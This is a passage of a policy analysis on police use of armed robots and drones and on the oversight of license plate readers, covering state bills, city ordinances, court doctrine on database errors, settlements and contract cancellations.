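People who study the police disagree about how far police use of force by robot would spread. One expert quoted in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis warned that once police have a power for the worst cases, they tend to use it in many others. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that departments hadn't wanted the specialized explosives for ending standoffs or the facial recognition for body cameras that companies had offered them. Deadly force by robot seems to have stayed rare since Dallas, which supports White. The expert's warning fits less-lethal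 force better, because tear gas by robot appears to have become routine enough for a governor to defend it.

### San Francisco and Oakland

San Francisco discussed armed robots in public because state law required it. California police must list their military-style equipment, give the public a chance to comment, and get approval from the city council or county board before they acquire or use it. In 2022 a supervisor, Aaron Peskin, proposed a sentence for the city's policy barring robots from using force against any person. The police replaced it with a rule allowing them to use robots for deadly force.

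On November 29 the Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. Only a few senior officers could approve their use. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots. The chief argued that "we need the option to be able to save lives". After a week of public protest, the board reversed its decision and temporarily barred police from using robots for deadly force.

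The rule the supervisors first approved would have prevented little. It didn't specify whose lives had to be at stake or whether waiting counted as an alternative. Brown had said in Dallas that there was no other option, and a San Francisco commander in his position could have said the same and complied with the rule.

Oakland's case was closer to what had happened in Dallas. Bomb squads fit robots with a disruptor, a device that breaks up a suspected bomb with a blast of water. Some disruptors use a shotgun shell to do this and can also fire live rounds. Oakland's police asked for authority to use robots armed with shotguns in certain circumstances, but dropped the idea in October 2022 after a public outcry. The hardware was standard bomb-disposal equipment, so a council that checks equipment requests only for weapons could approve it without noticing that it can fire live rounds.

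Har and Lauer reported that San Francisco and Oakland were the only California cities where police had publicly discussed armed robots under the state law. Before the law took effect, neither city's police had to ask the public. The other departments may have had no interest in armed robots, or may have expected to improvise.

### Companies that promise not to arm their machines

Axon, which makes the Taser, tried to go further than any police department had asked. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser drones that could be installed in schools. A few weeks earlier, the company's outside ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of Taser drones. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned over the announcement, and Axon paused the project.

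The board's members had no power to stop the product. They could only embarrass the company, and this time that worked. A company that cares less about embarrassment, or has no board, does not face this check.

In the same year, after a video of a rifle bolted to a robot dog spread online, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the companies. The pledge has exceptions for military use. It also binds only the makers, and in Dallas the customer added the explosive.

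A company can also change its position. Skydio supplies many of the drones that police send to emergency calls. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that he had "gotten some things wrong" by giving the impression that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. The question was about the military and Bry announced nothing for police, so EFF goes too far in concluding that the company won't restrict any customer. But EFF is right that a company's policy is weak protection if its chief executive can revise it in an interview.

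Schools may be the first place where armed drones become ordinary. Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida for the fall of 2026. Its drones are meant to distract a school shooter, crash into him and spray him with an irritant. The company's pilots fly them remotely from Texas. This use of force is permissible even under the five-step argument, and the case for it is better than for most robot force because children are in immediate danger, the shooter's location may be known, and the force is unlikely to kill.

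EFF's objections are mostly practical. The public demonstrations show drones hitting stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and a shooter who fires at a small moving drone may hit the children running behind it. Those are reasons to test the drones with moving targets and people playing bystanders before relying on them. The pilot who decides to ram somebody would also be a company employee hundreds of miles away, and on a small screen a plainclothes officer or a teacher with a gun could look much like the shooter. A school district should therefore settle in the contract who tells the pilot which person is the shooter.

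### Bills in California and Massachusetts

Boston Dynamics has also lobbied for laws against armed robots, since pictures of them are bad for its business. It sponsored California's AB 2681, which both chambers passed unanimously in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22 of that year. He supported some restrictions on drones, but objected that the bill would stop police from using robots for less-lethal force.

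Putman reports that the bill had no exceptions for police. The version that the state senate's committee analyzed in June 2024 had narrow exceptions for disposing of explosives and for destroying property during an imminent deadly threat. That version would still have prohibited police from repeating what they did in Dallas. It would also have prohibited the tear gas that Newsom wanted to keep, because it defined weapons to include chemical agents and stun guns. A ban on only deadly force would have met at least the part of Newsom's objection that he explained with an example.

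The same author, by then a state senator, tried again with SB 93 (California Legislature, *Weapons*, 2025). The bill would have banned only the operation of armed robots, and it exempted every federal, state and local employee acting within the scope of the job, so it would not have restricted police. It failed in February 2026.

The Massachusetts House of Representatives went further on May 20, 2026, when it voted 155 to 1 to pass *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026).

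| | California AB 2681 (June 2024 text) | California SB 93 | Massachusetts House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned acts | Making, modifying, selling, transferring or operating an armed robot | Operating one | As in AB 2681, plus possessing one |
| Tear gas and stun devices count as weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police may use armed robots on bombs | Yes | Police exempt | Yes |
| Police may destroy property in an emergency | Yes | Police exempt | Yes |
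| Police may use a weapon on a person | No | Police exempt | No |
| Punishment for a first offense | Fine of $1,000 to $5,000 | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | 18 months to 5 years in custody |

The Massachusetts bill would also make it a crime for anyone, including an official, to physically restrain a person with a robot. This would cover what the Lubbock team did, which the bill's exceptions for police don't exempt. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one to enter. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

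Summaries of the bill are looser than its text. Winchester News (2026) describes it as letting police use armed robots "to respond to imminent threats", which sounds like permission to repeat what police did in Dallas. The text allows only "the destruction of property" during such a threat. The Maine case shows that this still leaves a gap. An explosive that brings down a wall can also kill a person behind it, and the bill doesn't specify whether police may set one off when they know someone is there. State officials would have to settle that in regulations.

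The drafting has other faults. The exception for training refers to the wrong clauses, so read literally it covers practice at destroying property but not practice at bomb disposal. Police would have to report every quarter and record the date, target, purpose and legal basis of each use of an armed robot, but not who approved the use or whether anyone got hurt. The ban also might not cover an unarmed drone that rams somebody, since it has no weapon mounted on it.

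The bill had not become law by early December. It went to a Senate committee in May, and the Senate then added a similar ban to a larger economic development bill, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The House rejected the Senate's version of the larger bill on July 30, and the two chambers appointed negotiators. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Press Room* (2026) listed no agreement as of December 3.

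Any bill that doesn't reach the governor by January 5, 2027, expires. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted in November that lawmakers would finish all 13 bills then outstanding. If Hoodline's partly AI-written article *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026) is right, negotiators removed a similar ban from the 2024 economic development bill. The near-unanimous House vote suggests that the robot ban has few opponents, but it can still fail because of a dispute over something else in the package.

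Atlanta council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the H.A.L.T. (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) Act, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026).

In most of the United States, no rule specifically covers police arming a bomb robot with C-4. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, overstates the gap by writing for EFF that no laws protect Americans from police using armed drones and robots. California requires local approval, North Dakota has barred lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, and a 2018 federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the FAA authorizes it. But the federal law doesn't cover ground robots, and North Dakota's doesn't bar Tasers or tear gas.

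### What an authorization must specify

EFF wants to ban police robots and drones from causing any bodily harm, including through less-lethal force. A city that agrees can write a short rule with an exception for dealing with bombs. A city that wants to keep some force available, as Newsom did, has more to decide.

1. **The machines and the force.** The rule should cover drones and ground robots, along with tear gas, Tasers, ramming, pinning and anything that officers attach on the spot.
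2. **Whose danger counts.** The commander should name the people who will be in danger if officers hold back. Danger that would arise only if police chose to go in shouldn't count.
3. **Who approves.** One rank should hold the power, with a named deputy. The officers who propose the plan and the robot's operator shouldn't be able to approve it themselves.
4. **What that person must confirm.** Somebody has to have seen the target, on video or directly, and checked who else is within reach of the blast or gas. A face match, a plate alert or a risk score can't stand in for this.
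5. **What comes first.** The rule should require a warning over the robot's loudspeaker and time to surrender, unless someone would die in the meantime. It should also list waiting as an alternative.
6. **Who sets it off.** A person should trigger each use of force and be able to stop it until the last moment. If the radio link fails, the weapon must not fire.
7. **Care afterward.** Medics should be ready before the force, with a plan for reaching the injured person.
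8. **The record.** Police should keep the video, the names of those who asked and approved, the time of each step, any injuries, and every request that a commander refused.

It all has to fit on about a page, because a commander may have only 20 minutes, the time Dallas's SWAT team took. Brown could have completed most of it quickly, but the second item would have taken him longer because the danger he described afterward was to officers he had not yet sent in.

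## Finding out whether the rules are followed, and what happens when they are not

Rules for robots, plate readers and scores do little unless someone outside the police chain of command, such as an inspector general, a police commission or a council committee, can check whether officers follow them. These overseers need a current list of the tools in use, access to the logs without the vendor's help, independent accuracy tests, regular error reports and the power to suspend a tool, but few seem to have all five.

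### Knowing which tools exist

Federal agencies have had to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they use since a 2020 executive order, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Outsiders learned from the Justice Department's inventory, for example, that the ATF runs machine learning on airline travel data. But the inventories can be wrong. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had listed two AI systems for cybersecurity, one of which wasn't AI.

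Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and its immigration agency, ICE, fall short of even the minimal standards the Trump administration set. A 2025 White House memo tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, though an agency's own chief AI officer can waive this. In DHS's January 2026 inventory, ICE described its face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact and already in use, although it hadn't finished the impact assessment. The inventory let outsiders see that ICE had skipped a step but gave them no power to make ICE complete it.

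Local police usually don't have to publish a list. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, says departments often sign contracts without a council vote, after reading the vendor's marketing and calling another department that uses the product. Soyfer has a stake in the issue because he is suing cities over their cameras, but Brad Lehmann, a former police officer who teaches criminal justice in Virginia, also says many departments lack the capacity to vet new technology.

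Even a complete list of tools may not show what they do together. The Police Accountability Board of Berkeley, California (Berkeley PAB, 2026) described a set of Flock products that could find a car and send a drone after it, "all automatically, on one screen". It knew of no assessment of these products used together. The board accepted that buying everything from one company has operational advantages, but warned that a single outage or change of company policy could affect several systems at once.

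### Getting answers without the vendor

In March 2026, a resident of Williamsburg, Virginia, asked the police at the College of William & Mary how they shared data from their Flock cameras. The chief, Don Butler, wanted to be sure of his answer, so he asked Flock. A Flock vice president sent him a list of questions with scripted answers, including a denial that the company had been hacked, and told him to forward the email as it was. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) found that the reply did not directly address Butler's question. The college called the exchange standard and said it shares such information with the public.

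A department's own settings determine who can search its records, and a chief who can't look that up can't supervise that access, though it makes sense to ask the company how its product works. Flock also gives police a guide to speaking to city councils, in which it advises them to "spend less time defending the technology's capabilities" and to talk about local needs. Opponents of the cameras prepare their arguments too, so the coaching isn't scandalous, but a council shouldn't mistake the result for the department's own assessment.

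Two cities learned late that unauthorized agencies had searched their license plate records. ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* reports that a public records request revealed that more than 400 agencies had accessed the plate-reader system of Pflugerville, Texas, when only 83 had authorization. In Mountain View, California, the police chief disclosed that unauthorized agencies had searched the city's records for more than a year, according to Mountain View Voice. In both cities the access had been recorded, but nobody checked the records in time. A contract should let the city download the complete log at any time, including searches by other agencies, and give its auditor a separate account.

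### Testing accuracy and reporting errors

Flock has refused to sell cameras to the testing firm IPVM, which leaves buyers with the company's own accuracy figures. A 2024 piece in the ACLU's *News & Commentary about Automatic License Plate Readers* urges communities to reject products whose makers won't allow independent evaluation. The demand is realistic, because developers of facial recognition have for years submitted their algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory that publishes their error rates. No comparable public program for plate readers appears to exist.

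A city that already has cameras can do a basic test itself by drawing 1,000 reads at random, having someone type each plate from the photograph without seeing the software's answer, and counting the differences. At ten seconds a plate, this takes about three hours. Flock's accuracy figure of over 96 percent would mean about 40 errors at most if it refers to whole plates, and up to about 250 if it refers to single characters. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to tell these apart. The test won't reveal plates the cameras missed entirely, so the city should also drive some of its own cars past them in sun, in rain and at night.

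Error reports show what happened to people, which tests of the software's accuracy do not. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) identified only one place that regularly published such reports, Oak Park, Illinois. Its reports showed how often outdated records had led to mistaken stops. In 2025 the village's oversight board concluded that there was no evidence the cameras had played a meaningful role in any local crime investigation, and the village stopped using them.

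That gives other police chiefs a reason not to publish. Oak Park may have had no more bad stops than its neighbors, but it was the only one with a number critics could quote. A state would probably have to require reports from every department to get honest reports.

### Who can switch a tool off

The power to suspend a tool often belongs to the police. In August 2026 the council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, voted unanimously to ask that the city's 20 Flock cameras be removed or covered. It could only ask, because the police chief, whom the mayor appoints, has authority over the cameras (GBH, 2026). The chief had already suspended their use after an officer was accused of tracking her former partner with them. In Mountain View, the chief shut down all 30 cameras on February 2, and the council ended the contract three weeks later (City of Mountain View, 2026). Both chiefs seem to have acted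 sensibly, but a council shouldn't have to depend on a chief's judgment.

Even a police chief may not fully control the cameras his department uses. In Plymouth, Minnesota, where police had wrongly stopped automotive journalist Joel Feder, the council voted in September 2026 to end the Flock contract. Feder (2026) reports in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that the police suspended their own accounts the next morning and notified the company. That stopped officers from searching, but the cameras belonged to Flock and might still have been recording. After more than a week without a reply from Flock's headquarters, the chief had his staff unplug them. A contract should say how quickly the vendor must stop recording, when it must remove the equipment, and what happens to the pictures it has already stored.

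### Ordinances that require a vote

More than 26 US cities have passed laws known as Community Control Over Police Surveillance, according to the ACLU, which promotes them. These laws usually require public notice, then city council approval of a technology and a policy for its use, and a yearly report to the council. New York City's disclosure law does not require council approval.

San Diego's ordinance grew out of an earlier fight over cameras in streetlights, a project on which the city had agreed to spend $30 million, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). (PANA, an immigrant-rights group that reposts local reporting, is suing the city over its plate readers.) In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), advised the council to stop using the readers until the police corrected their annual report. The board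 also said neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance.

A month later the council approved the readers anyway, by 5 votes to 3. Times of San Diego (2025) called this the first council vote on the use of the technology since the ordinance took effect more than three years earlier, although the council had approved the Flock contract in 2023. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that members unanimously approved 52 of the meeting's 54 surveillance policies, including the one for SWAT robots, in an evening of nearly six hours that also had hundreds of public speakers. That left them little time to examine most of the policies.

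In mid-2026 the council voted again to continue with Flock. On November 12, news broke that police had allegedly used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Four days later the council voted 7 to 0 to end the program. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) quotes the mayor, who in October had said that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals" and now promised not to veto the decision. The ordinance let the council bring forward its yearly review, so it could act within days. But the advisory board had told the council about broken rules a year before, and members changed their minds only after a news story about an identifiable victim.

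Researchers have found weaknesses in the laws themselves. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and similar laws in five other cities. In notable cases, city employees had not recognized that a technology on their list relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council that thinks it is approving a camera won't ask about the error rate of its software. Ari Chivukula and Tyler Takemoto compared 16 of the ordinances in 2021 and found that they differ on who can enforce them. Where residents can't sue, enforcement is left to the city, whose own conduct the law regulates.

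An exemption weakened San Francisco's surveillance ordinance. The 2019 law banned city departments from using facial recognition and required the Board of Supervisors to approve other surveillance technology first. During the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder, police watched a business district's private cameras live for about a week without the board's approval. Activists sued, but a judge ruled for the city in 2022 because the law exempted tools that departments had used before, and police had used that camera network for the 2019 Pride parade.

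In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which the mayor had put on the ballot. Police can now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they give the Board of Supervisors a policy for it, and they can continue afterward unless the board votes to reject that policy. Supporters wanted police to adopt useful technology faster, which is a fair aim for something like a drone that follows a fleeing car. But if the board does nothing, police now keep the tool, which the old rule would have prevented. By the time the supervisors vote, the department will have a year of success stories that it probably chose itself. A compromise would let police start a trial at once but end it after 90 days unless the board had approved it.

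### When a court excludes the evidence

If oversight fails and police act on a wrong output, a criminal defendant can ask a judge to suppress the evidence. Two Supreme Court cases make suppression hard to get when the mistake was in a database.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police had stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way on a one-way street. They arrested him because their computer showed a warrant, and found marijuana during the arrest. A court had canceled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the computer record hadn't changed. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence, reasoning that the purpose of excluding evidence is to deter police misconduct and that court clerks, who had apparently made the mistake, have no stake in whether prosecutors win.

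*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to mistakes by the police. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a clerk to check for warrants on Bennie Herring, and a neighboring sheriff's office reported one that had been void for five months. The neighboring office's clerk discovered the error within about 15 minutes, but officers had already arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The Court allowed the evidence by 5 votes to 4. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that suppression is meant for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances "recurring or systemic negligence".

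That last phrase gives the defense an argument. In *Evans*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had already written that police couldn't reasonably rely on a system that has no way of keeping itself accurate and routinely leads to false arrests. To use this argument, a defense lawyer has to show a pattern of errors, and the best proof would be a department's own error reports. Oak Park's reports would have given a lawyer some of that evidence. Where nobody counts errors, each one looks isolated. Departments therefore benefit from not counting them, which is a good reason to make the reports mandatory.

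### Suing the officer or the city

Drivers whom police stop and release have to bring a civil rights lawsuit instead. Officers can respond with qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The facts of those cases have to be similar enough that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. Since *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, an officer in California who points a gun at a driver without reading the plate would struggle to get immunity, while an officer in Ohio could argue that no court there had ruled on the question.

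New technology makes the problem worse because the law on its use can be unclear. Under *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a judge may grant immunity for that reason without deciding whether the officer broke the law, which leaves it unclear for the next driver. Suing federal agents is even harder, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow a damages claim against a Border Patrol agent accused of excessive force. A driver stopped by a deputy on a Border Patrol tip can sue the deputy but has little chance against the agent who sent the tip.

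Cities and counties don't have qualified immunity, but *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) makes them liable only for their own policies or customs. A written rule, a decision by an official with final authority, or a failure to train officers can count. For poor training, *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) ordinarily requires a pattern of similar violations that the city knew about and ignored. So the person suing also needs the error reports, which hardly any department publishes.

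Suppose police stop a woman in a rental car. Thieves stole the car a month ago and its owner has since recovered it, but a clerk in another county never removed the plate from the hot list. The officers check the plate and the car against the database and find a current entry. Police detained two women in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022 because of a similar mistake.

| What she could try | What probably stops her |
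|---|---|
| Suppression | There was no evidence and no trial. If officers had found something, *Herring* would probably let prosecutors use it. |
| Suing the officers | The plate, the car and the listing all matched, so the stop was probably lawful. If it wasn't, they can claim immunity. |
| Suing the clerk | Carelessness alone doesn't violate the constitutional right to due process (*Daniels v. Williams*, 1986). |
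| Suing the town | A city generally isn't liable if its officers violated nobody's rights. |
| Suing the other county | She would have to prove that it knew its records were bad and did nothing. |

The law excuses the officers because they relied on the record, and the clerk because the error was only a slip. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), the Supreme Court found no violation of due process even though Linnie McCollan had spent several days in a Texas jail before anyone compared his face with the photograph on file. His brother had used his name when police arrested him. The driver in the rental case would have a better claim for excessive force if the officers had pointed guns at her while she was cooperating, and some states allow ordinary negligence suits against the government. If neither option is available, she may receive only an apology.

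A legislature could fix much of this by making the agency that enters a plate responsible for removing it and liable for a fixed sum, say $5,000, whenever an outdated entry leads to a stop. The driver wouldn't have to prove recklessness, and the agency would have a reason to keep its list up to date.

### What settlements change

Many successful claims end in a settlement. Aurora's settlement with the family its officers had held at gunpoint was more than 50 times as large as Toledo's with a driver who had faced a police dog and jail, so the amount is a poor guide to how serious the mistake was. Officers hardly ever pay. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments covered 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in police misconduct cases across 81 agencies. The department's own budget may not be affected either, if the money comes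 from the city's general fund or an insurer.

Settlements do more when they include rules. Pasco County's settlement bars the sheriff from bringing back his program. In 2024, Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom police had arrested after a wrong facial recognition match. The city agreed not to let officers arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, and to audit earlier cases in which police had used the technology to get a warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. A lawyer with a strong plate-reader case could ask for the same terms, along with published error counts.

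### Canceling the contract

Since 2025, many local governments have dropped plate readers. In February 2026, Michigan Public counted at least 30 places that had deactivated their Flock cameras or canceled their contracts since the start of the previous year. By October 22, the Institute for Justice (2026) had counted 284 across all makers. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes such surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026.

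The counts measure different things. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* covers only Flock and includes suspensions, while the Institute for Justice leaves out pauses and governments that switched to another vendor. The institute's list also seems to count the city of Newburgh, New York, twice, and it includes a few places that canceled before any cameras went up. Flock has 5,000 to 7,000 police customers, so 284 cancellations would be roughly 4 to 6 percent of them, which is a small share but growing fast.

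Cancellation is a poorly targeted penalty for mistakes, because a department whose officers check every plate can lose its cameras as easily as one whose officers check none. The institute gives a reason for most entries, and among the 30 for October 2026 only one, Cumberland, Rhode Island, mentions a local false arrest claim. The others mostly cite residents' objections, privacy, cost or distrust of Flock. One Missouri county canceled after company officials did not attend a meeting. Some Texas cities lost their cameras because state money ran out. Dallas lost 321, which its police chief expected to get back, according to WBAP's *Dallas Police To Deactivate 321 Flock Cameras* (2026).

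Ending a contract does punish the vendor, though, and one cancellation can lead to others. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, decided against renewal partly because the cameras were "less useful" once other local governments had left the network. But switching brands doesn't correct the hot lists. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras as well as Flock's. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without the council's approval, so the city now has one part of a surveillance ordinance.

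Police object that they are losing something that works. San Diego's department said license plate readers help it investigate crimes despite having too few officers, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Council member Raul Campillo called them "a proven tool" even as he withdrew his support. The objection has some force, since a camera can find a kidnapper's car when there is no witness, and an understaffed department will feel the loss most. But the police should be able to show how often that happens, which San Diego's published figures don't.

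Some places have bargained instead. San Jose's council voted unanimously in March 2026 to keep the city's cameras and tighten the rules, as its police chief had proposed, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026) reported that Los Angeles police let their contract lapse while they sought stronger protection for the data. A city as large as Los Angeles can probably get terms that a town with eight cameras can't, so smaller towns would do better to negotiate together.

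In September 2026 the council of Richmond, California, delayed approving plate readers until staff had compiled data on whether they solve crimes. Umanzor (2026), in *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*, reports that police warned the delay could leave them without working cameras by the end of the year. Both concerns were reasonable. A city can avoid this dispute by requiring the data in the original contract, due six months before renewal, so that the council can review it while the cameras are still running.
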